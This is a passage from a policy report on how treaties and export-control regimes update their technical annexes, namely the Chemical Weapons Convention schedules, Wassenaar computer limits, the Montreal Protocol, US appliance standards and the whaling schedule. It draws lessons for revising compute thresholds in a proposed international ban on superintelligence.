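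American experience suggests that enforcing deadlines in court can backfire. Campaigners had won court deadlines that led agencies to finalize five of the rules Congress struck down in 2025. The deadlines fell in the months when the next Congress could still strike the rules down, and the agencies now face limits on issuing similar rules. A US law requiring six-monthly threshold reviews would face the same problem before every change of president, unless Congress exempted the thresholds from the Congressional Review Act.

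Some British Acts use a strengthened affirmative procedure, in which ministers consult and show Parliament a draft before asking for approval. This lets MPs and outside specialists challenge a number in the draft while the minister can still change it. The extra stage often takes 60 days. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow by almost half in that time.

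## The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, is a working example of a general prohibition with a technical annex. Its main text forbids chemical weapons, and the annex lists particular chemicals. The 193 members can change the lists by a quicker procedure than amending the main text. They first did so in November 2019, when they added Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed decades earlier. By then a Novichok had killed a woman in England. Using it as a weapon broke the treaty even though it was on no list, because the ban does not depend on the lists.

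### A ban defined by purpose

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended use, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. The term covers all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes, which include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin.

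A waterworks can therefore store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water. Chlorine is in none of the schedules, but it becomes a chemical weapon if a soldier fills a shell with it. The reference to quantities gives inspectors a reason to doubt a stated purpose when the amount is too large for it. For example, a laboratory that tests antidotes needs grams of nerve agent and would struggle to justify holding a tonne.

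The three schedules determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, such as sarin. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that also have considerable peaceful uses, with the most widely traded ones in Schedule 3. A government that runs a Schedule 1 facility must describe it to the OPCW and declare each year's planned work in advance. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt. The schedules' introduction, reprinted in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

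The separation is not quite complete. Article II defines a riot control agent as a chemical "not listed in a Schedule", so adding a tear gas to any schedule would remove it from that category. The definition of a chemical weapons factory also refers to Schedule 1, but it also covers unlisted chemicals that could serve as weapons and have no permitted use above one tonne a year.

### How members change the schedules

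Changing the ban itself is very hard because a single government can block an amendment. Under Article XV, a third of the members must support holding a special conference. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it.

Members can change the schedules through a simplified procedure, which starts when one of them sends a proposal to the Director-General, the head of the OPCW's staff. The Director-General evaluates the proposal's consequences, and the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, recommends adopting or rejecting it. If no member objects within 90 days, the recommendation becomes final. If any member objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference, which includes all members. Under Article VIII, the Conference tries for consensus first but can then decide by a two-thirds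 majority of those voting. A single member can therefore delay a change but, unlike under a consensus rule, cannot veto it.

The Conference also decides whether a proposal is technical enough for this procedure. In the EU, judges can review whether a choice is technical or political, but under the Convention the governments that want the change decide this themselves.

Members have completed the procedure for two proposals, which they handled together:

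| Step | Time limit | Proposal by the US, Canada and the Netherlands | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member submits proposal | None | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General evaluates it | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019: adopt | 25 February 2019: reject |
| Members may object | 90 days from receiving the recommendation | Russia objects, 9 April 2019 | Burundi objects, 9 April 2019 |
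| Conference decides, if anyone objected | Next session | 27 November 2019: adopted | 27 November 2019: adopted after changes |
| Change takes effect | 180 days after notice to members | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The first proposal took 600 days to become law. Without an objection it could have taken about

90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days

so Russia's objection cost roughly eight months. If AI training became three times as efficient each year, a computation limit that was right on the day of the proposal would be three times too loose after 360 days and six times too loose after 600. Half of the shorter timetable is the 180-day wait at the end, which the Council or the Conference may change. A treaty on superintelligence could make that wait much shorter, since companies can stop a training run faster than governments can prepare chemical plants for inspection.

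### From Salisbury to Schedule 1

On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. In June, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same kind of nerve agent, and died days later. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. OPCW laboratories confirmed the chemical's identity.

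Ignorance only partly explains why the agent was missing from the schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments knew about the Soviet programme by the 1990s but kept Novichoks out of the negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new weapon.

*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how the treaty's Scientific Advisory Board, made up of independent experts, reviewed rumours about the agents in 2011 and found nothing to confirm them. The Director-General asked the board again in May 2018, and within two months it recommended that members consider adding new nerve agents to the schedules. It still lacked verified data on their structure and toxicity, and its independence could not make up for the information that governments withheld. The board urged governments to share what they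 knew, but only Russia publicly acknowledged responding. Russia sent copies of scientific papers and patents that its diplomats had cited to suggest that Western states might have invented the agents.

The board also could not start the procedure. In April 2018 Guatemala raised the idea of changing the schedules, and Russia called on the Director-General to draft a change. Kelle notes that those making such calls did not fully appreciate that a member had to submit a formal proposal. Nobody did so for another six months. An expert body for superintelligence could avoid this delay if it had the right to propose changes itself.

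The American, Canadian and Dutch proposal covered two large families of molecules. Each family has a fixed core and four positions where a chemist can attach a chain of up to ten carbon atoms. There are 879 such chains, leaving aside those that contain rings. Two positions can also hold a hydrogen atom instead, which makes 880 options for each. The other two are interchangeable, so they allow 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 combinations. By Kelle's count, a family described this way contains about

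880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10¹¹ molecules

and the rings and salts make the number unlimited. Most of these molecules have never existed, but a weapons chemist could not escape the entry by lengthening a chain by one carbon atom.

Russia's version of the same two families allowed only one or two carbon atoms at each position and covered seven molecules in all. Russia objected that the broad families might include substances with fairly low toxicity. They may, but chemists can still study a harmless member of the family after declaring it, and those who make less than 100 grams a year don't have to declare it. A broad entry is far less of a burden when it requires paperwork than when it imposes a ban. A superintelligence law that made it a crime to cross a threshold in its annex would not have this advantage.

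The Russian package also contained one Novichok with a different side branch, and two families of carbamates, another type of nerve agent, which the US Army had patented in the 1980s. Its fifth element was a list of 14 molecules that some publications had described as Novichoks. The Director-General found that these 14 did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Under guidelines reprinted by the OPCW (2019), members should consider whether anyone has developed or used a chemical as a weapon, and whether it is closely related to a listed agent. The Council could not agree on the 14 molecules, so it rejected the whole package.

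Months of negotiation followed. Russia offered to merge the two proposals, but the other sponsors refused. In September 2019 Russia dropped the 14 molecules, and the Conference adopted both texts, OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The adoption took a few seconds, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed that no government had to ratify the change.

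Governments that were accusing each other of murder and fabrication had agreed on a list of chemicals, which is encouraging for anyone who wants the United States and China to share an annex on AI. It helped that each side could get its own entries, and that a written standard gave Russia a reason to drop the weakest part of its package. But this is one success in more than 22 years, and it came after a death and a diplomatic crisis. It doesn't show how often members would agree to a routine update, or whether two-thirds of them would have outvoted Russia if it had held firm.

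### What the lists missed

The delay mattered for inspections because governments do not have to declare a facility they dismantled before the new entries took effect. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that in April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, Russia announced the demolition of the Shikhany institute, where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks originated. If the demolition was finished by June 2020, Russia never had to declare the site. AI developers could similarly exploit advance notice of a lower computation limit.

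The new entries also had gaps. They listed Russia's extra Novichok as a single molecule, without the rest of its family, and omitted a related family. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that weapons makers could use closely related unscheduled agents. In August, within eleven weeks of the change taking effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The OPCW (2020) found a nerve agent in his blood and urine that resembled two of the new entries but was not in the annex. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* notes that the treaty already banned all Novichoks, and that listing the rest would help with inspections and export controls.

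The treaty's ban covered the agent used on Skripal even though the agent was not listed until 2019. If the treaty had banned only listed chemicals, the attack would have fallen outside it, and adding the agent later could not have changed that without punishing people retroactively. But the ban did not deter whoever carried out the attacks, and nobody has responded with a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool. Forty-five governments formally questioned Russia about Navalny in October 2021. According to Kelle, Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address their questions.

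These two poisonings did not really test the general purpose criterion either, since Russia denied responsibility instead of arguing that unlisted agents were legal. Navalny's death in prison in 2024 came closer. Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) attributes it to epibatidine, a frog toxin. Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports that Russia called the accusation absurd and added that epibatidine falls outside the convention. Meduza explains that Russia wants toxins to come only under the separate treaty on biological weapons. This argument is weak because Article II covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin" and Schedule 1 has included two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, from the start. Still, it would have been harder to make if epibatidine had also been listed.

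### A change made without the schedules

Members have also narrowed what the treaty permits without amending a schedule. In October 2002 Russian special forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by releasing an aerosol of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The chemicals killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. Article II permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, so governments could argue that police may use chemicals of this kind. The Scientific Advisory Board advised in 2003 that scientists were unlikely to find one that was safe enough.

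In December 2021, the Conference decided in OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) that the aerosolised use of these chemicals does not count as permitted law enforcement. Members relied on the board's explanation that the dose is hard to control, because an aerosol spreads unevenly and people react differently. They also told the board to keep reviewing the science and to report at least at every review conference, which takes place roughly every five years.

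Fifty-two governments co-sponsored the decision (OPCW, 2021). It passed by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, and China and Russia voted against it. Abstentions do not count, so 89% of the votes were in favour, well above the required two-thirds, but the 85 governments were only 44% of the membership. Russia's envoy complained that the decision did not specify which of about 10,000 substances it banned, TASS reported. That omission would be a serious problem if the decision restricted drug companies, but it leaves other permitted uses alone, and a police commander knows without a list whether officers are about to spray a sedative into a building.

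Interpretation was also no faster than amendment. The decision came 19 years after the siege, although the experts had given their main warning within a year of it.

### Molecules and models

A ban on superintelligence could copy the Convention's separation of liability from its lists. A company that stayed under every threshold in the annex would still break the law if it knowingly built superintelligence. This works in chemistry partly because investigators can identify the substance. Two laboratories identified the agent in Navalny's samples within weeks, although it was not on any list. Once chemists know a molecule's structure, they can compare it with known poisons and check whether it has peaceful uses. The quantity is further evidence of the owner's intent.

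No comparable assay exists for an AI model's capability. Inspectors can read every number inside a model and still not know what it can do, so they have to test it, and the result depends on the tasks and tools they choose. Two models of the same size and design can differ greatly in ability because their developers trained them differently. An annex therefore can't describe a family of dangerous models by structure, as the Novichok entries do for molecules. Quantity is also weak evidence of purpose, because anyone with one copy of a model can make a thousand.

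Chemicals can also be hard to classify. Kelle observes that officials without chemical training often can't tell whether a molecule belongs to a listed family, and that software to help them still needs development and governments' approval. A chemist can usually tell them, but AI evaluators may disagree with one another, as they did over self-replication.

The purpose test would be the worst part of the convention to copy. Hardly anyone has a peaceful use for a tonne of sarin, but a company building superintelligence would probably say it wanted to cure diseases, and might well be sincere. Under a rule modelled on Article II, research and medicine would be permitted purposes, so the company would be exempt. ControlAI's draft avoids this by not accepting good motives as a defence. The general prohibition would have to depend on what a competent developer should expect the system to be able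 to do, and a court would have to judge that without evidence as reliable as a chemical analysis.

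## The record of the Wassenaar Arrangement control lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 governments that keep common lists of weapons and sensitive technologies whose export each should control. It offers the longest record of governments revising a numerical limit on computing power, which they have raised repeatedly as hardware improved. Members revise the lists every year, whereas members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 22 years to make their first change. But changes require consensus, so any one member can block them, and since 2022 Russia has blocked controls on some of the newest technologies.

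### How members agree and enact a list

Until 1994, Western governments coordinated export controls through CoCom, a Cold War committee that kept technology from the Soviet bloc and whose members could block each other's exports. In July 1996, governments set up Wassenaar as a looser, voluntary replacement, with Russia among the members. China has never joined. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that each member makes its own licensing decisions and may sell an item that another member has refused to sell.

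A government that wants to change the control lists takes its proposal to the Experts Group, where specialists from the member states negotiate the wording. The plenary, a meeting of all members each December, adopts the changes that no member opposes. The lists bind governments politically but not legally, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, so each government must then enact them in its own law. A growing number of non-members also apply them.

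An entry on the Wassenaar lists usually means that an exporter needs a licence, not that the sale is illegal. Wassenaar has no general prohibition covering products that the lists leave out. A product just outside an entry can normally be exported without a licence, unless a national rule restricts it because of who is buying it or why.

### Three decades of computer limits

Governments restrict fast computers because armies can use them to simulate nuclear explosions, break codes and manage battles. In 1992 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

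| Decision | Limit | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | US exports |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | US exports |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for others | US exports to countries such as China and Russia |
| 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS | Same countries |
| 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Same countries |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Same countries |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Same countries, then the Wassenaar list |
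| 2005 | 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS (new unit) | Wassenaar list |
| 2009 to 2015 | 1.5, 3, 8 and 12.5 weighted teraFLOPS | Wassenaar list |
| 2017 | 29 weighted teraFLOPS | Wassenaar list |
| Now | 70 weighted teraFLOPS | Wassenaar list |

From 1992 to 2002 the limit rose by a factor of

190,000 ÷ 195 ≈ 970

which is about one doubling a year. From 2005 to 2017 it rose 39-fold, doubling roughly every 2.3 years. The first figure is only approximate because the early limits applied to different groups of countries.

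Officials mostly set the limits according to which computers were already widely sold. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) justifies the limit of 28,000 MTOPS by the wide commercial availability of such computers, which made it "a realistic and enforceable control level". The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS reportedly matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. Congress's auditors complained that the administration had not worked out which military uses it wanted to prevent at each level, and that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable". Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a 958 MTOPS machine, about 1/200 of the 2002 limit. If an expert body raised a superintelligence threshold whenever several companies had passed it, the threshold would stay current but would be just as poor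 a guide to danger.

Members took longer to replace the unit than to change the number. A 1995 study for the US government concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, but Wassenaar kept it until December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought the replacement, weighted teraFLOPS, into American law. The new unit counts trillions of 64-bit operations per second, adjusted for the type of processor. It is now outdated too, because developers train AI with less precise operations. An Nvidia H100 chip is about 15 times faster at these, but a computer built around one stays below today's limit because the chip performs at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second. In October 2022 the United States set a separate limit for AI chips on its own authority, in a different unit.

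Limits on individual machines also did not cover clusters. In 1999 a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that Chinese buyers were linking slower computers to get more computing power. The draft superintelligence treaty avoids that gap by counting all the chips someone keeps outside a monitored facility.

### Telling Congress about every increase

A 1997 US law required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia. The president could raise this level, but only after reporting to Congress on foreign availability, military uses and national security, and waiting 180 days. In August 2000 President Clinton reported an increase to 28,000 MTOPS, which took effect on 26 February 2001. By then he had reported another increase, to 85,000, and Congress had shortened the wait to 60 days. *2002 Report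 on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) says the higher level took effect on 20 March, 22 days after the 28,000 level did.

McLoughlin and Fergusson mention no increase that Congress stopped. In January 2001, Clinton recommended repealing the reporting requirement, saying there was no meaningful standard to apply, but in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repeal. The reports continued to delay American compliance with Wassenaar. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Wassenaar members raised the computer limit in December 2009, and the president's report on the change dates from February 2011. After the 2015 increase, the report took six months, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) followed three months later.

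Almost all of these decisions loosened the limits on computers, as American manufacturers wanted. A computation limit on superintelligence would normally have to be lowered over time, so companies would benefit from every delay. The computer limits are good evidence that governments can keep updating a threshold when industry wants the change, but they tell us almost nothing about whether governments can tighten one against industry's wishes.

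### The control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the plenary added controls aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The experts defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that extracts data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside. They listed the tools for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but left the software itself uncontrolled because victims carry it on their phones.

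That wording covered much ordinary security research. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in a web browser. To prove the flaw is real, she writes a short program that gets past the browser's protections and makes it run her instructions. Her program meets the definition. She then emails the browser's maker in California to explain how the program works. Her explanation is arguably technology for developing intrusion software, and sending it abroad is an export, so she might need a licence to warn the company. Google and Facebook were among the companies that worried the rules would make security flaws harder to find and fix, according to Safekipedia's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

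The EU enacted the control at the end of 2014. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) adopted the other changes from the 2013 plenary but left the cybersecurity entries for a separate rule. It received more than 250 comments on its 2015 draft of that rule, most of them hostile, and the American government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 members exempted the exchange of information needed to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and narrowed the entry on tools.

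Fixing the mistake took four years, although no member was trying to keep it. The experts, who negotiated in private, seem to have understood spyware well enough but not the daily work of people who study it to stop it. American researchers avoided the original version only because Wassenaar's lists aren't legally binding. A treaty whose annex took effect automatically would have bound them. A researcher covered by an export control applies for a licence and waits, but a security firm covered by the hacking entry in ControlAI's draft could face criminal charges.

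### Blockage after 2022

Russia and Ukraine both belong to Wassenaar, so after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 each could still veto the other's proposals. SIPRI reports that the export control groups that include Russia struggled to agree on plenary statements, chairs and new categories of controlled items, but kept making small updates. In late 2022, Wassenaar's members agreed to new controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine motors.

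Wassenaar members did not agree on several newer technologies. Spain had proposed controls on advanced quantum computers and the Netherlands on equipment for making very small semiconductors, according to Safekipedia. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* attributes the failure to Russia's veto. The European Commission likewise blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes that Wassenaar and similar groups made in 2024. These accounts come from one side, and members keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders cannot check who objected to what.

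The latest published results come from the plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The statement doesn't give the number of proposals adopted or refused, and none of the changes it lists concerns quantum computers or AI chips. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

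A country at war could evidently still agree with its enemy's allies on parachute controls. A committee that works by consensus can therefore pass amendments every year without addressing the hardest items, and counting the amendments would not show this.

### The turn to plurilateral controls

Plurilateral controls are matching export controls that a group of willing states adopt outside a body that needs consensus. In 2024, Britain, Canada, Japan, the United States and others wrote very similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology into national law. The American rule, from September, let exporters send many of these items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a commercial reason to adopt them.

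The shared quantum entry shows that governments can agree this way on a fairly sophisticated threshold, which combines the number of qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) with the error rate. A machine with 34 qubits needs a licence only if its errors are very rare. The error rate below which a licence is needed rises in steps with the number of qubits, and from 2,000 qubits every machine needs one. An annex on AI could similarly combine computation with a test score, so that a smaller model would be covered only if it was unusually capable.

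The EU found it harder to act without Wassenaar because the EU's common control list was supposed to follow Wassenaar's decisions. Seven member states wrote national lists in the meantime, and Hogan Lovells notes that these could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. In May 2024, EU ministers agreed to look for a way to adopt controls that Russia had blocked, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

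The Commission relied on existing law, which lets it amend the list by delegated act to reflect commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the export control groups. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) then added the items, although Wassenaar had not. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) explains that lawyers call this approach "Wassenaar minus one".

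A company that needed a licence for one of the new items might dispute this reading. It could argue that governments accept a commitment as members of Wassenaar only when Wassenaar adopts it, and that Cyprus, an EU member, does not belong to Wassenaar. A court might well side with the Commission, since the wording is loose and the governments had agreed. But legislators writing a criminal ban would do better to authorise this kind of shortcut expressly, since it could send someone to prison.

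The update entered into force on 15 November 2025, less than six months after the member states gave their commitments but about three years after the blockage began. Britain brought in similar entries a month later, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). The EU repeated the method in September 2026 with an update that combines Wassenaar's 2025 decisions with extra commitments by member states and adds more computing chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). British regulations with both kinds of change were due to take effect on 1 December 2026, a year after the plenary, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

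National rules can be much faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect the day it was published in November, with public comments to follow. It restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries.

| Route | Example | Time to take effect | Who applies it |
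|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, then national law | Wassenaar's 2025 changes in Britain | About a year after the plenary | 42 members and some non-members |
| Agreement among willing states | EU update of 2025 | Under six months after the commitments, about three years after the blockage began | 27 EU states; Britain and others have similar rules |
| One government | US rule of November 2026 | Day of publication | The United States |

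The faster routes cover fewer governments, and the American rule shows how a government can try to compensate. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, none of which belongs to Wassenaar, because the chips might be diverted. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on their own companies. This pressure may work while those countries depend on American technology, but they had no vote on the rule and have less reason to enforce it willingly than a standard they had helped to write.

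Export controls that cover fewer countries are often still acceptable, because a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and this small group can keep both from most buyers. But a ban on building superintelligence has to bind the developers' own governments. If one major AI power stays out, the others can deny it chips but can't make its laboratories stop working on superintelligence.

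### When two states hold the veto

If the United States and China ran the draft superintelligence treaty's council by agreement, its small size would help in ordinary times. Suppose that each member independently objects to 2% of proposals. With 42 members and a consensus rule, the chance that a proposal passes is

0.98⁴² ≈ 43%

and with two members it is 0.98² ≈ 96%.

The advantage disappears once a member decides to block changes for its own reasons. When Russia blocked changes at Wassenaar, the other 41 members could still coordinate. If China or the United States blocked changes in the council, "minus one" would leave a single government. A two-thirds vote, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would not help either, because with only two members it would still require both to agree.

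A blockage would also do more damage to a computation limit than to most of Wassenaar's lists. With training efficiency tripling each year, a three-year deadlock would leave the limit 27 times too loose, and the EU took roughly that long to bypass Russia's block.

If the treaty set only a minimum standard, as Wassenaar's lists do, either government could lower its own limit without the other's consent. But a stricter domestic limit would hold back that country's laboratories while its rival's continued their work. A government might accept this if it believed the danger was close, but if it was less sure, it would probably wait for the other to act first.

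Allies could apply pressure from outside the council by withholding chips from whichever side refused. This would work better against China, which still relies on foreign chipmaking equipment, than against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips. China would see that imbalance before signing and might ask for a promise that nobody would use export controls to force a change in the annex.

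Wassenaar's record after 2022 suggests that members can agree on small revisions to existing entries even during a war between members, while attempts to add controls on new technologies are much more likely to fail. The drafters of a two-power treaty would therefore be wise to agree on as many categories as possible before signing, including abilities that no model has yet shown, and to leave the council mostly to adjust numbers. Even agreeing on numbers might be harder than Wassenaar's record suggests, because Russia had little to lose by accepting a revised entry for parachutes, whereas either power could expect a lower computation limit to cost its leading companies billions.

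## Amendment rules that make tightening easier than relaxing

A Wassenaar member can block a proposal to lower a computer performance limit as easily as one to raise it, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the same two-thirds vote to add a chemical as to remove one. A superintelligence annex could instead require fewer votes to tighten a limit than to relax it.

It makes sense to require more agreement to raise a computation limit than to lower it, because the harm from a limit that is too high may be impossible to undo. Somebody may train a system that nobody can control or recall. A limit that is too low costs companies money and delays some useful research, but the expert body can raise it the next year.

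However, an overly strict limit is a recoverable mistake only if members can relax it in practice. If relaxing it takes more votes than anyone can ever get, both mistakes are permanent and the argument is much weaker. Even a limit that is later relaxed can cause permanent losses, such as the death of a patient waiting for a drug that the limit delayed.

### The Montreal Protocol's two speeds

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) commits governments to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members can change the timetable for a listed chemical through an "adjustment". They circulate the proposal six months ahead, try for consensus and, if that fails, decide by a two-thirds vote. Adjustments need no ratification. Under the clause reprinted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an adjustment binds every member and normally takes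 effect six months after members are notified. To control a new chemical, members must amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

Members used both procedures at several meetings, so we can compare their speed. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* and *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997) give the dates for the adjustments.

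| Meeting | Adjustments took effect after | Amendment took effect after |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 251 days | 773 days |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 301 days | 566 days |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 261 days | 784 days |

Some adjustments are tiny. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 members lowered the cap on HCFCs, which manufacturers used as substitutes for worse chemicals, by changing a percentage in the text from "Three point one" to "Two point eight".

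The two-thirds majority originally also had to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the controlled chemicals, which protected the largest users. The London amendment, reproduced by UNEP, replaced this requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. A superintelligence treaty could similarly require separate majorities among countries with large AI developers and among those without.

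The protocol is weaker evidence for a one-way rule than its record of steady tightening suggests. The adjustment clause does not limit members to tightening. They tightened largely because substitutes became available, often from the companies that had made the old chemicals. A company that has to abandon superintelligence has no comparable substitute to sell. Members have also adopted their adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a large country would react if the others outvoted it.

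### American rules against backsliding

US law forbids the government from relaxing energy standards for household appliances. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) quotes the rule that the energy secretary "may not prescribe any amended standard which increases the maximum allowable energy use". The Department of Energy must review each standard within six years and can only tighten it or leave it unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026).

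The ban on backsliding has worked in court. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration raised the minimum efficiency rating for central air conditioners to 13, and the Bush administration tried to lower it to 12. The *Petitioners Brief NY v. Abraham* argued that the ban applied as soon as the department published the stricter standard. A federal appeals court agreed in 2004, and the minimum of 13 remained in place.

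The Trump administration has tested the rule much harder. In May 2025 the Energy Department announced 24 actions to change efficiency standards. It argued, among other things, that the law protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute, so the department could undo its own later improvements. Legal Planet objects that this would return some requirements to decades-old levels. According to the Congressional Research Service, two of the 24 actions were final rules that have taken effect. One repealed the definition of "showerhead" and the other withdrew a group of gas products from coverage, so both changed what the standards applied to without changing the numerical limits.

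The rule also binds only the department. Congress revoked three of the stricter standards in 2025 under the Congressional Review Act. *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs* (Farah, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider its decision upholding standards for furnaces and water heaters, because the government had changed its position on them. An administration that cannot repeal a strict limit may therefore get rid of it by declining to defend it in court.

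Tightening a standard through a faster procedure risks having it overturned in court. In 2024 the US Department of Energy set standards for stoves through a "direct final rule", which is faster than ordinary rulemaking. States challenged the rule, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them. NEFI's *Court Of Appeals Overturns Biden DOE Rule On Appliances* (2026) attributes the result to the department's failure to follow the normal notice and comment procedure.

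Opponents of a standard cannot ask the department to relax it, so they have reason to attack the one-way rule itself. In February 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would allow the department to revoke standards and would abolish the six-yearly reviews. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Don't Mess With My Home Appliances Act* (2026) describes a version in which a standard would also lose its force if a check within two years found it unjustified. The bill is now with the Senate.

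American water law is less strict, and probably a better model. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory's renewed permit generally can't allow more pollution than its last one. But officials may relax a limit if they made a technical mistake, or if new information would have justified a weaker limit at the time. A new regulation or test method does not count as new information. An AI annex could use the same test. Members could then raise a limit after learning that a supposed breakthrough had failed, but not merely because a new government preferred a higher number.

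### Whales and cannabis

The 1946 whaling convention sets catch limits in an annex called the Schedule. Any change to the Schedule needs three-quarters of the votes cast, whether it protects whales or allows more hunting. Adopted changes take effect after 90 days, but they do not bind a government that objects in time.

In 1982 members of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling. The motion won 78% of the votes cast and would have failed if two supporters had switched sides. The commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) still sets commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". It also provides for a comprehensive assessment by 1990, after which members would consider other limits. But the zero limit had no expiry date, so it stayed in force whatever the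 assessment found.

A majority against the moratorium has not been enough to end it. In 2006, members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration calling it "no longer necessary", but lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes (Kenny, *Whaling moratorium threatened*). This autumn, Antigua and Barbuda and several other countries proposed a resolution toward resuming commercial whaling, but it was withdrawn on the last day of the meeting (Kessler, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

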